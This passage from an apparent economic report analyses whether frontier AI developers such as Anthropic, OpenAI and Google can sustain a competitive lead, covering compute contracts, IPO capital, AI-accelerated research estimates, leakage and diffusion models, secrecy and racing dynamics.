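Buying through a cloud company can lower some of these costs. A business that buys Claude from Amazon can try another model there without a new account or contract. Amazon then has a closer relationship with the customer than Anthropic does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn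 in first-half revenue*, reports that more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the year to September, but five customers account for about a quarter of revenue. Losing a few of those five could do serious damage.

Asoni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contested Ground* that the economics of generative AI differ from those of social networks and other internet businesses of the 2000s, where early leads often lasted. Drawing on their article, Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute advises companies to avoid becoming dependent on one supplier while prices and products are still changing. Companies that follow this advice help keep the market open.

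### Buying computing power before rivals do

A developer that cannot keep its customers by other means might try to secure the computing power its rivals will need. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all on computing and infrastructure. It expects to incur nearly half of this by the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). About $69.8 billion falls due in the year from September 30, 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

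Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists Anthropic's agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity with Amazon and another five with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom. AI companies often measure computing capacity by the electricity it uses. The total is about five times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had in 2025, according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*. OpenAI also signed infrastructure deals worth hundreds of billions of dollars that year.

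Buying computing power early is an advantage only if it turns out to be worth more than the buyer paid. So far that seems to be happening. Anthropic says in its filing that computing bought at short notice "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. The company still had to buy a lot at short notice, which it gives as the main reason for its return to an operating loss in the third quarter. A rival without long contracts would have to pay the higher price for all its computing power.

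The same contracts could become a burden. If a developer agrees to pay $100 million a year for capacity, and two years later new chips provide the same capacity for $60 million a year, a follower that waited would pay 40 percent less. If demand is also lower than expected, the developer would have to pay for computers it does not need. Anthropic has some protection, because about $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on conditions or include a right to cancel.

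Contracts have not reliably kept computing power from competitors, either. The rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI and its data centres in Memphis. It rents some of that capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* (2026). OpenAI lost its lead in revenue even though it had, by one estimate, about twice as much computing power as Anthropic. Long contracts probably do more to keep out small companies than to decide which large one wins.

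### Access to capital

These commitments require enormous amounts of money, so access to capital could also be something a company secures first. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 and went public in November. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offered 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78. Anthropic gave up little control in return, because a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board.

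Anthropic's listing and a private sale of shares raised $107 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Pejic, who argues that the race is now between Anthropic and Google. Anthropic can now sell more shares to the public, and Google can fund AI with money from its other businesses. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027. Pejic expects investors to compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's and demand a much lower price for OpenAI's shares.

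It is too early to rule OpenAI out. In November it was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation and had already completed the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times. Pejic also thinks Anthropic's restrained debut has made investors more cautious, but Anthropic's shares rose by about a third in the week to December 1.

### Old moats, open competition or something in between

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj applied Teece's ideas to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024). They expect knowledge about AI models to be hard to keep secret, but think a few established companies control the complementary assets, such as computing power and access to customers. They therefore predict a concentrated market in which newcomers mostly play subordinate roles. They suggest the best hope for open models may be a large technology company that gives its models away to weaken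 its competitors.

Anthropic, a newcomer founded in 2021, has more AI revenue than OpenAI, but it depends heavily on established companies. Rijo reports that it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, and that all three resell its models. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake at about $74 billion on paper in the spring of 2026, based on a valuation of Anthropic of only $380 billion. These companies can profit from Anthropic's success even when their own models lose to it, much as owners of specialised assets do in Teece's theory.

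In *Generative AI* (2026), a report commissioned by the CCIA, the consultancy RBB Economics is more optimistic about competition. It finds that prices are falling steeply, that rivals keep overtaking market leaders and that start-ups are winning most of the new revenue from AI applications. It recommends that governments watch the market and hold off on broad rules for now. The CCIA is a trade association whose members include Google and Amazon, so it has a clear interest in that recommendation.

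OpenAI's loss of the revenue lead and the falling prices both support the finding about leaders. But leaders can overtake one another even in a market that few other companies can enter. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, according to You and Bye, more than half of an estimated total of just under $200 billion for all generative AI. Every other company that mainly develops models was earning less than $1 billion a year when last measured. The OECD similarly describes competition among model developers as lively so far, but warns that established companies may become entrenched, especially in hardware and data. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) describes computing power as the most serious bottleneck.

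*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the outcome as undecided. Its four scenarios depend on how interchangeable models become and how much a competitive one costs to build.

| | Building a model takes little capital | Building a model takes a lot of capital |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | "Generic AI": applications and distribution earn most of the money | "Brent Crude AI": a few huge companies sell nearly identical models, and owners of infrastructure gain most |
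| **Models differ** | "Specialized Frontiers": companies with their own data lead in particular fields | "Big AI": the leading developers share high profits |

Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. Gahntz thinks only "Big AI" would justify what investors are paying for the leading developers. A lead in models would be worth much less in "Brent Crude AI", because customers would buy whichever model was cheapest, as they do with oil.

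At the end of 2026, building a leading model takes a lot of capital, so the market is somewhere in the right-hand column. Whether models are interchangeable seems to depend on the task. Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook told Axios, in *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO*, that an expensive Claude model can cost less per finished job because it succeeds more often. For example, a model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs an average of $1.11 per finished job. A model that costs 60 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $1.20, not counting the cost of checking the failures. On an easy job that both models always finish, the second is 40 percent cheaper, so the customer has little reason to stay with the first.

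## Whether a lead in AI could feed on itself

AI models now do part of the work of building better AI models. If they speed up that work enough, the developer with the best models will improve fastest, and its lead will grow. Earlier technology leaders got little such help from their products. Netscape's Navigator browser, for example, did not help programmers write its next version. The nearest parallel is the experience curve, in which sales lower a firm's costs and lower costs bring more sales. But chipmakers learned so much from one another that production experience alone seldom protected the leader for long. Whether a lead in AI lasts would similarly depend on how much the leader's own models speed up its work and how much its rivals learn from the leader.

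### What a lead of a few months is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the lag between the winner and the runner-up in earlier technological races between states. That lag was usually between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

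If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will finish before a rival a few months behind has started. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together and a lag of months will hardly matter. Bostrom thought a takeoff lasting months could have either outcome. The lags researchers have measured between AI developers so far are mostly well under a year, which is at the short end of his historical range.

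Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even in a slower takeoff, the leader could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. A lead of a fixed number of months is worth more when progress is faster, because the leader gets further in each month.

If a capability index now rises 12 points a year, a four-month lead is 4 points. If the pace triples and the follower still trails by four months, the gap grows to 12 points, as much as AI now improves in a year.

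The argument holds only if the follower stays four months behind, though, which depends on who speeds up. The next table shows the position in each case a year after starting with a gap of 4 points. The third column assumes the follower keeps its current speed.

| Who triples their pace | Gap after a year | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level | How long ago the leader was at the follower's level |
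|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 points | 4 months | 4 months |
| Both | 4 points | 1.3 months | 1.3 months |
| Only the leader | 28 points | 28 months | 9.3 months |

When both companies speed up equally, the lead stays the same in points but shrinks in months. Kokotajlo's effect appears when something fixes the delay in months, such as the time a follower needs to study a new release and train its own model. The last row also shows a problem with the usual backward-looking measurements, which would put this follower about nine months behind even though it needs more than two years to reach the leader's level.

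### A simple model of feedback and leakage

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each company has the same basic speed and gains extra speed from its own AI models at a feedback rate *a*. The follower also closes part of the gap by learning from the leader, at a leakage rate *k* per year.

leader's speed = basic speed + a × leader's capability

follower's speed = basic speed + a × follower's capability + k × gap

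Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the gap, G:

dG/dt = (a − k)G

The gap therefore grows only if a is larger than k. Both companies use their own models, so only the extra help that the leader gets from its better models matters.

| | Gap at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feedback (a = 0.8, k = 0.3) | 10 | 16 | 27 | 45 |
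| Strong leakage (a = 0.3, k = 0.8) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

A larger initial lead would raise every number in the table without changing whether either row rises or falls. A lead of any size would therefore grow if feedback is stronger than leakage and shrink if leakage is stronger.

A steady gap is harder to interpret. Suppose leakage (k) is stronger than feedback (a), but the leader also gains 5 extra points a year from owning more computers. The gap then settles at 5 ÷ (k − a), which is 10 points if k exceeds a by 0.5. Open-weight models have stayed several months behind closed ones for a while, which could happen with weak feedback and moderate leakage or with much more of both.

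The model leaves out luck and holds a and k fixed. In practice, a would fall if improvements became harder to find, and k would fall if companies kept their secrets better.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best outside evidence on feedback comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders rarely see. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team also reviewed staff surveys, figures on computing power and the scores of unreleased models.

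The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier research may not have sped up as much.

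The acceleration is clear only when models the public cannot use are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. If feedback is creating a lead, it would therefore appear late in rankings of released models.

Anthropic's own estimates are close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning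 threshold. On November 10 the company said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically faster progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

Anthropic has published much larger figures for its employees' output. In the second quarter of 2026, its developers produced about eight times as much code as before they had coding agents. The company calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from the code figures that coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some colleagues at METR disagree. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic also estimated that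 Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

### Why a tenfold gain may only double progress

These figures are compatible with only a doubling of progress, because much of the gain in researchers' work is lost before it reaches a finished model. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, explains this loss in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

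Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress and AI speeds up only the methods, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, 2.5 times as fast is enough.

Finding better methods takes researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of the researchers' effective work, so tripling progress takes nine times as much work.

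Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at its new speed. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling progress takes ten times as much effective work, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

A one-time doubling of the leader's speed widens its lead, but for the lead to keep growing by itself, the speed has to keep rising. Cotra thinks it could rise very quickly, as better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check it.

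Computing power may also deserve more of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more computers for their experiments. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress on methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing, progress becomes twice as fast. AI's help then accounts for 46 percent of the acceleration, and Tadepalli likewise puts its share at under half. The split between AI's help and computing matters to followers because a rich rival can buy computers without first being ahead.

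### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's figures measure how much research its agents can do, but not how much faster its models improve. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, the company estimated that in October its agents finished 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to customers. If a company still needs people for some steps, those steps will limit how fast it can work.

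Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from October 2026, reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the effect appeared very recently or is too small for the index to detect.

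The difference between Anthropic and Google may be real, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its staff use them heavily, or the two companies may be measuring different things. If the difference is real and lasts, Anthropic should pull away from Google, and it held the highest score on Epoch AI's index in late 2026. But the top position had changed hands often in the previous year, so a few months in first place is weak evidence of a lead that feeds on itself.

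### What the leaders can keep to themselves

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes it knows something useful that its rivals do not yet know.

A company that doesn't release a model prevents rivals from distilling it and has more time to use it for research before they see it. If the model speeds up AI research enough, that research might be worth more than the lost sales.

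Theft is the strongest reason to expect secrecy to fail. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a framework with five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. People generally place AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months, so a state that falls behind may be able to steal the leader's model. That state would still need the skill and computers to run and improve the model. A stolen copy would also close the gap only once, whereas knowing the leader's methods would let a rival keep up afterwards.

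Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country facing defeat might sabotage or even attack the leader's data centres. This would narrow the gap by slowing the leader rather than by helping the follower, as leakage does.

Their answer to the feedback argument itself is weaker. They accept for the sake of argument that AI might improve itself very quickly, but reply that this speed makes people more likely to lose control of the leading models, in which case no company or country would hold the advantage. This may be a good reason not to race, but it does not show that the follower's models would catch up.

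The law professor Gilad Abiri makes a more historical argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that in a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted nearly 12 times as much private investment in AI in 2024. If money and computers could lock in a lead, they should have done so then.

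People also carry knowledge out of the leading companies, often legally. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had earned their first degree in China. Abiri points out that a contract can forbid someone from sharing a specific secret, but trade secret law lets people take their general skill and experience to a new employer.

Abiri's figures probably overstate how much the gap has narrowed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024, but two models that both get nearly everything right will have similar scores even if one is much more capable. The comparison also ends in February 2025, around when other measurements show the gap at its smallest. Because it predates the acceleration at Anthropic, it provides little evidence of how well leakage counteracts strong feedback.

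How much of a leader's advantage leaks to rivals also depends on what the advantage consists of. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that better algorithms had contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number.

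This is partly encouraging for followers. An employee can remember an algorithm or a rival can rediscover it, and a follower that learns it can apparently train a very good model without the largest computers. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding new algorithms takes many experiments. A company with few computers might therefore be able to copy each advance but not make the next one.

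### Why the last part of a gap is the hardest to close

The economist Li Gan separates these two abilities in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's word for what this section has called leakage. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer and has less to copy.

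Suppose the follower is 100 points behind. Its own research gains 3.4 points a month, and it also picks up 13.2 percent of whatever gap remains. At first it gains 16.6 points a month, so it is about six months behind at its current speed. Now suppose the leader stops completely. Gan's formula for the time the follower needs is

ln(1 + initial gain from diffusion ÷ gain from own research) ÷ diffusion rate

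which here is ln(1 + 13.2 ÷ 3.4) ÷ 0.132, or 12 months. A follower that depends on copying takes twice as long to draw level as its six-month lag suggests.

A follower that relies on copying has trouble taking the lead, because once it catches up it has nobody left to copy. It won't overtake a leader that keeps advancing at least as fast as the follower's own research, even if the leader's methods spread freely. Google overtook the older search engines with a better method of its own, the kind of advance a pure imitator would lack.

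In Gan's fuller model, research speeds up as models improve. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. If the two countries' models were equally good, the follower's own research would run at 13 percent of the leader's speed. The leader could therefore devote less than 1 percent of its computing power to research and still stay ahead. But a follower with as much research capacity as the leader, starting from the same six-month lag, would catch a leader that had stopped advancing in 4.4 months without copying anything.

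Better secrecy helps the leader only moderately in this model. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

The fuller model also supports Kokotajlo's point about fast progress. It uses an 18-month takeoff, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Kokotajlo now leads. The leader covers half the distance in the last three months. A follower that stayed six months behind would be only about 30 percent of the way when the leader finished.

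All these results depend on a scenario, because Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lag and the catch-up time. Nobody has measured that rate. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), considers the case where every company publishes its findings at once, which would keep any of them from getting ahead. Actual releases fall well short of that, because they come late and companies keep some research private.

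### A leader that chooses to wait

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, up to the same maximum speed. It leaves out both feedback and leakage. A follower already moving at the maximum speed can close the gap only if the leader slows down. The leader may do so because an AI disaster would end its profits, and the danger grows as AI gets further ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, when the risk is high enough, the leader eventually slows down and lets the follower catch up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research.

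Hidden models make that restraint harder to sustain. Suppose both firms have agreed to develop at half speed, and each sees the other's work only when it is deployed, six months later. A firm that secretly goes at full speed gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices. If both then race, the gap stays at three months for good, assuming nothing leaks. Feedback would make cheating even more tempting, because the cheater could use its hidden lead to go faster.

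### Rough values for feedback and leakage

METR's estimates give a rough idea of *a* in the simple model, where the leader's speed is multiplied by e^a each year. This estimate of *a* assumes that the acceleration at Anthropic built up over about a year.

| Assumption about Anthropic | AI's effect on its pace | Value of a |
|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest estimate, all due to AI | 1.1 times | 0.1 |
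| Twice the pace, half of the gain due to AI | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Twice the pace, 80 percent of the gain due to AI | 1.8 times | 0.6 |
| METR's highest estimate, all due to AI | 2.9 times | 1.1 |

Gan's fuller model has diffusion closing 10.6 percent of the gap each month, which makes k about 1.3 a year. That is higher than every value of a in the table, so the lead would shrink. If secrecy halved the leakage, k would be a little over 0.6. Feedback and leakage would then roughly cancel out in the third row, and the lead would grow in the fourth. The value of k comes from a scenario and the value of a comes from one company's partly redacted data, so the comparison cannot establish which is larger. It does suggest that feedback as strong as METR's central estimate would not be enough by itself to make the lead grow, and the leader would also have to prevent its rivals from getting most of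 what it learns.
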